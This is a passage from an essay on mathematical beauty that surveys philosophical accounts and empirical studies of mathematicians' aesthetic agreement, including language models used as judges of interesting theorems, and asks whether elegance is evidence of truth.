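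This explains why being told a theorem is less satisfying than working through its proof, and why people reacted as they did to the proof of the four-colour theorem. A person can imaginatively follow the plan of that proof but not the thousands of checks. The account explains the appeal of Euler's identity less well, because people admire it as a statement, often without thinking of any proof. The feeling of fit can also mislead. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem that convinced mathematicians for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Breitenbach can accept this, because she does not claim that the search for understanding guarantees truth.

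Blåsjö thinks she and other philosophers stop short because they want to protect the rationality of science. He drops that aim and defines a beautiful proof as one that is "cognisable", meaning that the mind can grasp it as a whole and still see what each detail does. An ugly proof consists of calculations, tricks and lists of cases that the mind can only check one step at a time, which strains the memory. David Hilbert, Hermann Minkowski and Adolf Hurwitz used to discuss mathematics on a daily walk to an apple tree, and Blåsjö's practical test of a beautiful proof is whether they could have explained and enjoyed it on the way.

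Euclid's proof could easily be explained on a walk, but the four-colour proof could not. Milnor's argument could be explained this way only among topologists. Euler's identity passes the test when proved as a fact about rotation, but much less clearly when proved by manipulating infinite series, so one theorem can have a beautiful proof and an ugly one. Blåsjö's main argument for his account is that it explains beauty and ugliness by the same cause. He criticises Ulianov Montano for explaining the ugliness of computer proofs by gaps in the reader's experience, but the beauty of other mathematics by objective features such as symmetry and a small number of steps.

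These explanations are less opposed than Blåsjö suggests, because symmetry and brevity may be what lets a mind grasp a proof as a whole. His test also counts too many proofs as beautiful. The proof that every number ending in 0 is even would take a few seconds of the walk, but no one admires it. Cognisability may be necessary for beauty, but beauty also requires something like Hardy's seriousness.

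Memory has a larger role in Blåsjö's account than in any other. Without the strain on memory, many ugly proofs would be less ugly, and a mind that could survey all the checks in the four-colour proof at once might even find it beautiful. Some ugliness would remain, since remembering every step of a calculation is not the same as seeing where it is going. On Breitenbach's account, a mind that remembered everything would still have to invent its proofs and could still enjoy doing so. Only a mind that immediately saw every consequence of every axiom would have no use for imagination.

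### Schmidhuber's rule for beauty and interest

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the observer's knowledge into part of a formula. Let C_t(x) be the number of bits an observer needs at time t to describe x, using everything the observer knows by then. Among comparable things, the one with the smallest C_t(x) is the most beautiful to that observer. Interest is the rate at which the description is getting shorter:

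interest = −dC_t(x)/dt

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, C_t(x) is the length of the best description the observer actually has, not the shortest that exists.

Suppose a string of 1,000 bits represents the first 1,000 odd primes in order, with a 1 for each prime that is the sum of two squares, such as 13 = 4 + 9, and a 0 for each that isn't, such as 7. Fermat's theorem on sums of two squares, which Hardy ranked among the finest in arithmetic, implies that the 1s mark exactly the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. A number theorist who recognises the string can store it as this rule, in perhaps 50 bits, but a student who sees no pattern needs all 1,000 bits until she works out the rule.

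| | Theorist | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed on Monday morning | 50 | 1,000 |
| Bits needed on Tuesday morning | 50 | 50 |
| Interest during the day between | 0 | 950 bits a day |

Under the same rule, the string is beautiful to the theorist and ugly to the student on Monday morning. By Tuesday both find it beautiful, and neither is interested in it any longer. The judgement depends on what the observer knows, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine, but Schmidhuber includes this dependence deliberately, to explain why tastes differ.

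The rule needs the restriction to comparable things, since otherwise a blank page would be more beautiful than Euclid's proof. Proofs of the same theorem are comparable, and Euclid's is very short for anyone who knows about division. But "0 = 0" is shorter than Euler's identity, so anyone who wants to avoid ranking it as more beautiful must first decide that the two aren't comparable. The rule is also hard to apply to the four-colour proof. The program that runs the checks is far shorter than a written record of them, so the proof could count as compact for a computer, but a person can't run the program in their head and gets no benefit from its shortness.

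Schmidhuber's rule works best for the exotic spheres. Before 1956 mathematicians could assume that there was one smooth seven-dimensional sphere, and Milnor's discovery lengthened their description of the subject. In 1963 he and Michel Kervaire shortened it again by showing that there are exactly 28, counting mirror images separately, and that they combine like the hours on a 28-hour clock. The rule therefore predicts that the discovery would be surprising but not beautiful, and that the classification would be beautiful. This fits Rota's recollection and may explain why later mathematicians were more generous.

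Unlimited memory would not change the length of descriptions, so beauty by this definition would remain. It would remove the practical reason for wanting short descriptions, which is to save space, but an agent that found shortening rewarding in itself would keep looking for shorter ones.

### What each account predicts

If Hardy is right, trained judges should mostly agree, and further training should reduce their disagreements. Non-human mathematicians should recognise the same economy and depth, though different proofs might surprise them. Rota also expected agreement among people who know a theory thoroughly, but on his view other minds would share their judgements only if they found the same theorems enlightening. If beauty is just explanatory power, judges who disagree about a proof's beauty should also disagree about how much it explains, and a non-human mind would share human taste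 to the extent that it needed the same things explained.

Kantians expect agreement for a different reason. Kant thought that someone who calls a thing beautiful demands everyone's agreement, on the basis of mental powers that all people share. He also wrote that beauty exists only for human beings, who are both animal and rational. On this view, a mind without imagination might prove Euclid's theorem without feeling anything. Blåsjö likewise predicts that people will agree as far as they share the same cognition, allowing for differences in training, but gives no reason to expect agreement from a mind with a different design.

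Schmidhuber's rule predicts that observers of any species will agree if they know the same things and encode them in the same way. It also predicts that experts and beginners will differ, as the theorist and the student did on Monday morning. Trained mathematicians have human brains and have learned much of the same mathematics, so strong agreement among them would fit all of these accounts.

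## How far judges of mathematics agree

The physicist Paul Dirac claimed that mathematical beauty is the same in all countries and at all times. Rota also expected mathematicians to agree about it, and many people who think beauty is objective cite this agreement as a reason for their view. Since 1990, surveys and experiments have found both wide disagreement and close agreement, depending partly on how researchers asked the question.

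### Rating one theorem or proof at a time

In the survey that put Euler's identity first, Wells asked readers to score theorems from 0 to 10. He received 76 questionnaires and averaged 68 of them. Of the other eight, one gave every theorem 0, with the comment "Maths is a tool. Art has beauty", and the rest had many zeros, tens or blanks. Leaving these out probably made the readers seem to agree more than they did. Even so, Wells concluded that the idea of broad agreement was "at best grossly oversimplified". Some readers marked down Fermat's theorem on sums of two squares, one of Hardy's favourites, because it lacked a simple proof, while others marked theorems down for being too easy. Wells thought the survey too small and crude to support strong conclusions.

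Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked 112 mathematicians to judge the same proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. The theorem is that if finitely many points in a plane do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof starts with every line that passes through at least two of the points. Among all pairs of a point and a line that misses it, the point P and the line ℓ are the pair with the smallest distance between them.

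Suppose ℓ passed through three of the points. The perpendicular from P meets ℓ at Q, and at least two of the three points would lie on the same side of Q. Call the nearer one A, which may be at Q itself, and the farther one B. Then A would be closer to the line through P and B than P is to ℓ. This is impossible, because no pair is closer than P and ℓ. So ℓ passes through exactly two of the points.

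Aigner and Ziegler chose this proof for *Proofs from THE BOOK* and called it "simply the best". The mathematicians rated how accurately various adjectives described it, and their ratings for "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking" added up to an aesthetic score between 4 and 20. Only 31.5 per cent scored it above the midpoint of 12, and 60.4 per cent scored it below. Neither their field nor career stage predicted their scores.

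This is strong evidence of disagreement about one proof, but the adjectives did not include "beautiful" or "elegant". A reader could find the proof very elegant but not profound, since it uses only school geometry.

### Beauty and simplicity among eighty adjectives

The four adjectives came from an earlier study, *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), which asked 255 mathematicians each to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately 80 adjectives described it. Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Apart from a group of adjectives that hardly anyone applied to their proof, such as "careless" and "flimsy", the ratings varied along the four dimensions of aesthetics, intricacy, usefulness and precision.

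The correlations with "beautiful" are relevant to several accounts of beauty. A correlation of 1 would mean that proofs rank in the same order on both adjectives, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| Elegant | 0.75 |
| Ingenious | 0.60 |
| Enlightening | 0.57 |
| Efficient | 0.33 |
| Explanatory | 0.20 |
| Simple | 0.08 |
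| Ugly | −0.48 |

"Beautiful" and "elegant" had the highest correlation of any pair of adjectives, so mathematicians don't seem to separate the two as Rota did. The correlations give more support to his link between beauty and enlightenment. The low correlation between "beautiful" and "explanatory" is a difficulty for the view that beauty reduces to explanation, although mathematicians may not use "explanatory" as philosophers define it.

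The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was too small to distinguish from zero. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that people associate beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember, so they come to mind first when someone asks for a beautiful one. Raters used "simple" as the opposite of "difficult" and "intricate", so the result suggests that beautiful proofs are about as hard to follow as other proofs. This is stronger evidence against equating elegance with ease than against equating it with economy, because a proof can achieve much with little and still be hard.

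Because each mathematician rated a different proof, the study can't establish whether any two of them would agree.

### The influence of reputation

Citations for mathematical prizes regularly praise the winner's work as beautiful, and few mathematicians publicly object, even though these ratings suggest that they disagree considerably about beauty. One possible explanation is that mathematicians adopt one another's opinions. Inglis and Aberdein tested this in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* They recruited 203 mathematicians at British and American universities to judge the Sylvester–Gallai proof, and analysed the answers of 194. A random half saw a note that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*.

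Pure mathematicians who saw the note gave the proof an average aesthetic score of 12.69, compared with 10.55 for those who did not. Applied mathematicians and statisticians gave it an average of 10.43 with the note and 10.81 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Inglis and Aberdein think the note affected only pure mathematicians because they were more likely to know about Erdős's Book, as he worked mainly in pure mathematics. The note did not affect ratings of the proof's intricacy, precision or usefulness, so it seems to have changed opinions specifically of the proof's aesthetic qualities.

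They conclude that conformity could explain why mathematicians seem to agree in everyday life, but admit that the experiment does not rule out intrinsic beauty. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often misjudge the length of a line after hearing others misjudge it, even though its length is objective. But as they point out, anyone can check a line with a ruler, and there is no comparable instrument for beauty. A realist could also say that readers who know a proof is famous look harder for its merits and find some that other readers missed. The experiment can't distinguish this from deference.

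### Comparing two proofs at a time

Two people with the same taste can give different ratings. Suppose one mathematician scores three proofs 18, 14 and 9 on the scale from 4 to 20, and another scores them 13, 10 and 6. They rank the proofs in the same order, but one puts the middle proof above the scale's midpoint and the other puts it below, so they would seem to disagree if they had rated only that proof.

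Sa and colleagues avoided scales by showing people two items at a time and asking which was more beautiful. People are generally better at comparing two things than at judging one against a standard, as experiments on temperature and the pitch of sounds have shown. From many such choices a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a score β. The model takes the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j to be

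1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

In the first study, 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates each made 20 comparisons among 20 equations. The scores from British and Chinese mathematicians had a correlation of 0.846, and those from British mathematicians and undergraduates 0.781. The ranks of five of the equations show both the agreement and its exceptions:

| Equation | British mathematicians | Chinese mathematicians | British undergraduates |
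|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's identity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythagoras's theorem | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The derivative of eˣ is eˣ | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| Gauss–Bonnet theorem, which links a surface's curvature to its overall shape | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Second Bianchi identity, a law about the curvature of space | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The undergraduates may have had a low opinion of the Gauss–Bonnet theorem only because few of them had studied it. Opinions of the derivative of eˣ are harder to explain this way, because every mathematician knows it.

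Shorter equations tended to score higher. Among British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered the expected score by 0.89, nearly a quarter of the range. The effect was similar among undergraduates, but among Chinese mathematicians it was too weak to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with the earlier finding about simplicity, because the number of characters in an equation has little to do with how easy a proof is. Length is also only a rough guide, since the Bianchi identity has just ten characters and came last or nearly last.

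In a second study, 31 British mathematicians each made eight comparisons among eight proofs. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ranked first. To check that the scores reflected more than chance, Sa and colleagues repeatedly split the judges into two random halves and compared the scores from each half. The average correlation was 0.643, slightly lower than the correlations of about 0.7 for equations.

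These correlations measure agreement between groups, which can be much stronger than agreement between individuals. Suppose 60 per cent of mathematicians prefer one proof to another. Two large groups will almost certainly rank the proofs in the same order, but two mathematicians chosen at random will make the same choice only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). We can estimate agreement on the eight proofs by putting their scores into the formula above. Euclid's proof scored 1.132 and the second proof 0.444, so about two-thirds of choices between them should favour Euclid. Across all 28 pairs, two mathematicians would make the same choice about 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent if they chose randomly.

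The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mathematicians as a group have a stable order of preference, at least for these equations and proofs, but individuals often depart from it. Sa and colleagues attribute the earlier disagreement mainly to the use of rating scales. This is plausible, but testing it would require both ratings and comparisons of the same proofs.

Other experiments also found moderate agreement. Samuel Johnson and Stefan Steinerberger asked 300 people without special training how similar each of four mathematical arguments was to each of four landscape paintings. Inglis and Aberdein report that the answers were not random, but that the most popular match for any argument attracted only 37 per cent of people, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

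Gregor Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues had 20 mathematics undergraduates and 20 other undergraduates sort 64 equations into nine piles, from least to most aesthetic. Each pile had to contain a fixed number of equations, so students could not differ in how generously they rated the equations overall. The mathematics undergraduates agreed with one another more than the other students did. Both groups preferred equations they already knew.

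Mathematicians don't always judge the same equation the same way twice. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki and colleagues had 15 mathematicians rate the beauty of 60 equations, then rate them again in a brain scanner two to three weeks later. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.612. Part of the change may be due to the scale, which ran from −5 to 5 the first time but offered only "ugly", "neutral" and "beautiful" in the scanner. Equations rated beautiful produced more activity in a brain region associated with beauty from other sources. This suggests that the mathematicians had a genuine aesthetic response, though such a response may not track anything objective.

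### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Mathematicians can find a theorem interesting without admiring its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, interested them for more than three centuries before anyone proved it. Interest is easier to study on a large scale than elegance, because mathematicians leave a record of which results they consider important.

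The preprint *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) used such records from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics written in the programming language Lean. Mathlib contains about 237,000 theorems written by hand. Gangloff looked at three ways people single out a theorem: listing it among the main results of a file, including it in a curated list such as "100 theorems", or calling it by a name in the documentation.

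He then measured features of every theorem, including the length of its statement, the length of its proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results beneath it, and how many areas of mathematics its proof draws on. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are these measurements, a theorem's score is

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

where each weight w records how much a feature counts for or against a theorem. For each way of singling out theorems, Gangloff found the weights that best separated the chosen theorems from the rest.

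He measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen theorem from those singled out scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the rest. Suppose people have singled out A and B but not C, D or E, and the scores rank them A, C, B, D, E from highest to lowest. Of the six pairs with one theorem from each group, only B and C are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

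Gangloff also fitted a single set of shared weights to all three practices together. The table compares it with the weights fitted to each practice:

| How people single out theorems | AUROC with own weights | AUROC with shared weights | Above-chance signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result of a file | 0.783 | 0.758 | 91% |
| Curated list | 0.833 | 0.829 | 99% |
| Name in the documentation | 0.830 | 0.822 | 98% |

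The last column is the ratio of the two AUROCs after subtracting 0.5 from each. For main results, this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 0.91.

The practices mostly picked different theorems with similar features, so these percentages are not rates of agreement about particular theorems. For any two practices, only 3 to 10 per cent of the theorems singled out by either were singled out by both. The earlier percentages also cover only what the features can detect. Even the separate weights put about a fifth of pairs in the wrong order, and some of those errors may reflect differences in taste that Gangloff did not measure.

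Gangloff thought that algebraists and probabilists, for example, might value different features, but separate weights for each area of mathematics predicted no better than pooled ones. He did find small differences between individual authors when he recorded which results they stated in their introductions, in a sample of about 20,000 research papers. Each author's preferences were consistent across different halves of their work.

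The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on long chains of earlier results. But a proof is often more elegant when it is short and relies on few earlier results. Euclid's proof takes a few lines, and Gangloff uses it as a counterexample to judging a result by the length of its proof. A long proof can therefore suggest that a theorem is interesting while being less elegant itself, so agreement about interest is not evidence of agreement about elegance.

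Gangloff tested whether the weights described more than one community's habits by applying them to two other libraries, Metamath's set.mm and HOL Light, using the five features that all three libraries share. In set.mm, the weights identified members of the "100 theorems" list almost as well as weights fitted to that library (AUROC 0.769 compared with 0.778). In HOL Light, they identified theorems named after people better than weights fitted to that library (0.749 compared with 0.715). But they failed on results with other names, such as the commutative law. Their AUROC for these in set.mm was 0.416, worse than guessing, while weights fitted to set.mm reached 0.691.

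The success with "100 theorems" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same list was one of the four that Gangloff used to find the shared weights in Mathlib. Different people wrote the proofs in set.mm, but they worked from the same list of famous theorems. The theorems named after people are a better test, although mathematicians everywhere learn those names too.

### Language models as judges

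Developers of systems that generate mathematical conjectures often use a language model to pick out the interesting ones. Gangloff compared this method with his own by having Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rate each Mathlib theorem from 0 to 9, with the theorem's name hidden. Ratings based only on the statement had an AUROC of 0.759 for main results, 0.814 for curated lists and 0.767 for named theorems. On a smaller sample where the model was also given the proof, its ratings did about as well as Gangloff's features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Combining the features with the model's ratings gave better predictions than either alone.

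Gangloff thinks the model did better on curated lists because it had learned which results mathematicians teach and treat as landmarks. To check whether it had also memorised which results particular papers emphasised, he tested it on 1,418 papers that appeared after its release. It predicted which results the authors had put in their introductions slightly better than it had for older papers, so it was not simply reproducing memorised papers.

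The judge was much less reliable in some other tests. For 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions. After he removed trivial variants, the judge rated the real theorem highest in 45 per cent of groups, whereas random choice would have picked it in 26 per cent. For definitions its AUROC was 0.549, hardly better than guessing. Counting how often later work used a definition gave better results, but that count isn't available when a definition is new. Qwen2.5 and the larger Llama model that Gangloff used as a check both date from 2024, so newer models might do better.

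Even a perfect score would not show that a model found the same things interesting as people do, because Gangloff's prompt asked how significant or central "working mathematicians" would consider each result. The model may be predicting human interest, much as a critic with no feeling for music could learn to predict which songs other critics will praise. Asking people and models to rate the same items for themselves would be more informative. Gangloff cites a 2025 comparison of human and model judgements of mathematics problems, by Shubhra Mishra and colleagues. Ratings of how interesting a problem or theorem is would still not show whether models recognise elegant proofs.

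### Agreement within one mathematical culture

Sa and colleagues doubt the objection that their British and Chinese participants belong to the same mathematical culture, because Chinese schools put more emphasis on memorisation and some leading Chinese mathematicians have tried to preserve a national style. Wu Wen-Tsun, for instance, promoted the algorithmic methods of ancient Chinese mathematics. Despite these differences, the two groups aren't independent, because mathematicians in both countries use the same notation and learn many of the same theorems. They may also have heard that Euler's identity is beautiful before anyone asked them to compare it with another equation.

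Familiarity could produce some of the agreement, and Sa and colleagues did not ask which equations their participants knew. They found that equations did not score higher when their descriptions mentioned more mathematicians, but the number of mathematicians mentioned is a poor measure of an equation's fame. The description of Euler's identity, probably the most famous equation on the list, mentions only Euler.

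The effects of training are also ambiguous. Mathematics undergraduates agreed with one another more than other undergraduates did, as Hardy would expect. But training in wine tasting or classical ballet would make people's judgements more alike too, whether or not it taught them to detect anything objective. The close match between undergraduates and professionals does count against Hardy's insistence on technical skill, at least for equations.

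Agreement supports the existence claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if beauty were not objective. To use invented figures, suppose the agreement in these studies had a 90 per cent chance if mathematical beauty is objective, and an 80 per cent chance if mathematicians merely learn a shared taste. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then raise the probability that beauty is objective from 50 to only 53 per cent. Shared training makes agreement likely on either view, so finding more agreement among people with the same training would not change the result much.

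Disagreement between individuals does not settle the question either, because a group's preferences may be more reliable than its members', just as the average of many guesses at a weight is often close to the truth. But averaging helps only when people's errors differ. If training gives everyone the same bias, a larger group will have that bias too.

Language models add little independent evidence, because people wrote most of the mathematics they are trained on. The two models Gangloff tested came from different companies, and their ratings correlated at 0.895. That could reflect something about the theorems, but it could equally reflect how much of the same human writing both models were trained on. Gangloff similarly treats agreement within one culture as evidence only of intersubjectivity, and notes that he could study only the choices of people doing mathematics today.

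## Whether elegance is evidence of truth

Agreement among people with the same training can't show whether their taste responds to anything outside them. A better test is whether elegant theories tend to turn out true. The answer also bears on the valuation claim. If elegance indicates truth, every agent that wants true beliefs has a reason to attend to it, whatever its tastes, just as a sailor who wants to avoid storms has a reason to watch a barometer.

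Elegance is evidence of truth if true theories are elegant more often than false ones are. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed theories are true, and that 6 of the true ones and 18 of the false ones are elegant. Then 6 of the 24 elegant theories are true, so learning that a theory is elegant raises its probability from 10 to 25 per cent. A physicist who accepted theories for their elegance alone would still be wrong three times out of four. No one has counted the elegant theories that failed as well as those that succeeded, so the real figures are unknown.

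### Dirac's trust in beautiful equations

Dirac (1963), in *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature*, makes a famous argument for trusting beauty. He recounts how Erwin Schrödinger looked for a beautiful equation for the waves that Louis de Broglie had associated with particles. Schrödinger's first equation took account of relativity but gave the wrong results for the electron in a hydrogen atom, and he abandoned the work for some months. He then noticed that a rougher version, without relativity, agreed with observation, and published that instead. Dirac attributes the original disagreement to the electron's spin, which no one knew about at the time. He concludes that physicists should care more about the beauty of their equations than about agreement with experiment, because a mismatch may come from minor features that later work will clear up.

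Schrödinger's story supports Dirac's moral less well than Dirac suggests. The equation that Schrödinger abandoned, now called the Klein–Gordon equation, describes particles without spin. It was wrong for the electron, which has spin, so its disagreement with experiment came from a real omission. Dirac's own equation of 1928, which includes spin, is a better example. It had solutions with negative energy, and as Asvin G recounts, Dirac could not dismiss them as artefacts and predicted a new particle, the positron, which experimenters found in 1932. Even so, the equation's beauty did not settle how to interpret these solutions, and Dirac had first suggested that they described protons.

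Another of Dirac's aesthetic judgements has not done so well. Three constants, the speed of light c, the electron's charge e and the reduced Planck constant ħ, combine into a pure number:

ħc / e² ≈ 137

Dirac expected a future theory to explain the number 137, and to derive either e or ħ from the other two constants. Deriving e would need a square root, and he thought square roots did not belong in basic equations. He therefore guessed that ħ was the derived constant, and that the uncertainty relations, which contain ħ, would not survive in their present form. More than sixty years later, no accepted theory explains the number or derives ħ in this way, and physicists still use the uncertainty relations.

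In the same article, Dirac describes a conflict between two kinds of beauty. The gravitational field has ten components, but six are enough to describe everything physically important. Picking out those six destroys the symmetry between space and time, so Dirac doubted that the symmetry is fundamental. Even someone who trusts beauty may therefore have to choose between a more symmetrical description and a shorter one.

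Elegant theories can also be completely wrong. Profumo cites Johannes Kepler, who in 1596 derived the spacing of the planets' orbits by nesting the five regular solids inside one another. Astronomers then knew of six planets, which have five gaps between them, and there are exactly five regular solids, so the theory explained the number of planets as well as their spacing. It explained a great deal with very little, but the match was a coincidence.

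### Wigner's puzzle

The physicist Eugene Wigner offered an argument that does not depend on one equation. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), he observes that mathematicians devised most of their advanced concepts to show their ingenuity and sense of beauty. Nothing in everyday experience suggests complex numbers, for example, and a mathematician asked to justify them would point to the beautiful theorems they make possible. Yet physicists can hardly state the laws of quantum mechanics without them.

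Wigner was most impressed by theories that turned out far more accurate than the evidence behind them. Newton could check his law of gravity only to about 4 per cent, but it proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Werner Heisenberg's rules for calculating with atoms applied only to motions that repeat regularly. Max Born noticed that the rules matched those for multiplying matrices, tables of numbers that mathematicians had studied long before. Physicists then applied matrix mechanics to helium, whose two electrons don't repeat their motions regularly. The calculated energy agreed with experiment to one part in ten million.

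Albert Einstein remarked that physicists are willing to accept only beautiful theories. Wigner replies that this could explain which theories physicists believe, but not why those theories are so accurate. His reply works well for helium, because physicists had settled on the theory before anyone did the calculation. It is weaker as a claim about mathematics in general, because physicists use only a fraction of mathematical concepts, as Wigner grants, and a large enough stock of concepts would contain some useful ones by luck.

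His third example, quantum electrodynamics, is one of his best cases of mathematical success, but it complicates the link with beauty because Dirac considered the theory ugly. The theory, which describes light and electrons, predicted a small shift in hydrogen's energy levels to better than one part in a thousand. But its equations give infinite corrections to the electron's mass and charge, which physicists remove by a procedure called renormalisation. Dirac found this procedure illogical and thought physicists valued it only because its results agreed so well with experiment.

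Wigner warned against inferring that a theory is true because it is accurate. For example, the free-electron theory of metals treats electrons as if they moved independently through the material. Physicists regard it as a crude approximation, yet it describes many properties of metals and insulators extremely well. Wigner compares physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who opens each door on the first or second try, and begins to doubt that each door has only one key. If several theories would have worked equally well, the success of a beautiful one is poor evidence that it is the true one.

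### Three explanations of the link

Physicists may find successful theories beautiful because the theories succeeded. McAllister (1996), in *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, calls this the aesthetic induction. He argues that a scientific community values a property of theories aesthetically, such as a kind of symmetry, in proportion to the empirical success of recent theories that had it. For example, if theories that people can visualise have done well and theories based on mechanical models have done badly, the community will come to prefer the first kind and expect more from it.

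The process resembles the way pharmacologists came to trust double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor researchers know who is receiving the drug. No one could have deduced from the aims of science that such trials work best, but experience showed that they do. McAllister adds that a community first needs other tests of a good theory, such as consistency with the data, or it would have no successes to learn from.

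On this account, if a new theory succeeds without the properties that scientists have learned to admire, they will find it ugly until their taste catches up. McAllister thinks this happened with Kepler's elliptical orbits, because astronomers had long preferred circles, and again with quantum theory, which gave up determinism and pictures of what happens inside atoms.

McAllister finds no guarantee that any aesthetic property goes with success, but he argues that scientists who continue long enough will find such a property if there is one. He thinks the evidence doesn't support Einstein and many others, who believed they had already found one. If he is right, a physicist's sense of beauty is a summary of past results and adds nothing for someone who already knows them. A civilisation with a different scientific history could have different tastes, although its tastes and ours should grow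 more alike if theories with the same properties kept succeeding for both.

The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed a more surprising explanation in *The Applicability of Mathematics as a Philosophical Problem* (1998). He argued that mathematicians choose concepts by human standards of beauty and convenience, and that physicists then guess new laws by analogies that make sense only in terms of those concepts. One such guess starts from the energy of a free particle, E = p²/2m, where p is its momentum and m its mass. The physicist replaces E with the operation iħ∂/∂t and p with −iħ∂/∂x, and applies both sides to a wave ψ:

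iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2m) ∂²ψ/∂x²

Deriving Schrödinger's equation for a free particle involves replacing energy with the operation iħ∂/∂t, though no physical similarity between the two justified the substitution in advance. Steiner concluded that the universe looks friendly to human minds, because guesses guided by human taste have worked so often.

Steiner's conclusion depends on how often mathematical analogies have failed, which is hard to estimate because physicists seldom publish analogies that lead nowhere. Mathematical taste may also be less human than he supposed. Much of mathematics grew up alongside physics, so the concepts mathematicians find natural may already reflect the world. If Steiner is right, however, beauty can be a guide to truth for people but not for every intelligence. An alien with different standards of beauty would have no reason to expect them to lead to truth, though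 it could study human taste and use that as a guide.

A third explanation treats the link between elegance and truth as partly an illusion. People may mistake the ease of taking something in, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign that it is correct. *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment* (Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer, 2008) tested this with sums made of dot patterns. In two experiments, participants saw patterns for the numbers to be added and for the proposed total, and had to decide quickly whether the addition was correct. The patterns were symmetric in some sums and asymmetric in others.

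Symmetry made people more inclined to call a sum correct, whether or not it was. If symmetry had helped them to count or estimate, they would have accepted more correct sums and rejected more incorrect ones.

The experiments show a bias in hasty judgements about arithmetic, which are very different from a physicist's judgement of a theory. Fluency also does not seem to fully explain expert taste, since mathematicians seem to find beautiful proofs about as difficult as other proofs. But the bias shows that people can feel that something beautiful is probably correct even when its beauty is unrelated to its correctness.

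The Inquirer's *Why is physics beautiful?* gives a reason to trust our sense of beauty: evolution disposed people to find beautiful whatever helps them understand the world correctly. This is plausible for regularities that mattered to survival, such as the path of a thrown stone. It is much less plausible for quantum mechanics, because preferring the right equation for an electron did not help our ancestors have more children.

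### Solomonoff's prior

These explanations concern human feelings, but an agent without such feelings might still have a reason to prefer simple theories if simplicity makes a theory more probable. Solomonoff made this idea exact by treating each hypothesis as a program that predicts the data. He gave a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before any data arrive.

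Suppose hypothesis A has a 40-bit program and hypothesis B has a 50-bit program. Counting only these two programs, the odds in favour of A are

2⁻⁴⁰ / 2⁻⁵⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

A second machine could work exactly like the first, except that it runs B when it receives A's 40-bit program and A when it receives B's 50-bit program. It is still universal, but on this machine the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of B. Description length, and any prior based on it, therefore depends on the choice of machine.

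Evidence can overcome the difference. Suppose B gives each new observation twice the probability that A does. Ten observations cancel odds of 1,024 to 1 against B, and twenty turn them into odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour. Agents who started from either machine would soon agree. They would not agree if A and B gave every observation the same probability, as "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" do until the cutoff date. Only simplicity would then separate the hypotheses, and the agents would measure it differently.

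Solomonoff's method also guarantees a limit on its poor predictions. If a 40-bit program generates the data, the method will give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 40 times, even in an infinite sequence. This is because it gives the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻⁴⁰, however long the sequence gets. That probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to each successive bit, and each poor prediction cuts the product by at least half.

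Some writers take this guarantee to justify a preference for simplicity. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg criticised this argument in "Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor" (2016). Any prior that gives the true hypothesis a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ has the same guarantee, even if that weight was chosen for reasons unrelated to simplicity. He also showed that changing the universal machine amounts to changing the weights on the same class of computable hypotheses. The guarantee requires the truth to belong to this class, but it does not require the truth to be simple or give any reason to think that it is.

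The rules of probability require probabilities to fall eventually as programs get longer, but they don't require an agent to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most a million rival hypotheses can each have a probability of one in a million or more. There are infinitely many possible programs, so nearly all long programs must have a lower probability than that. But probabilities could rise with length before they begin to fall, so an agent could consistently prefer million-bit programs to hundred-bit ones.

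### Uniform ignorance

One way to avoid favouring any hypothesis is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that under this assumption all learning methods have the same average error on cases they have not seen.

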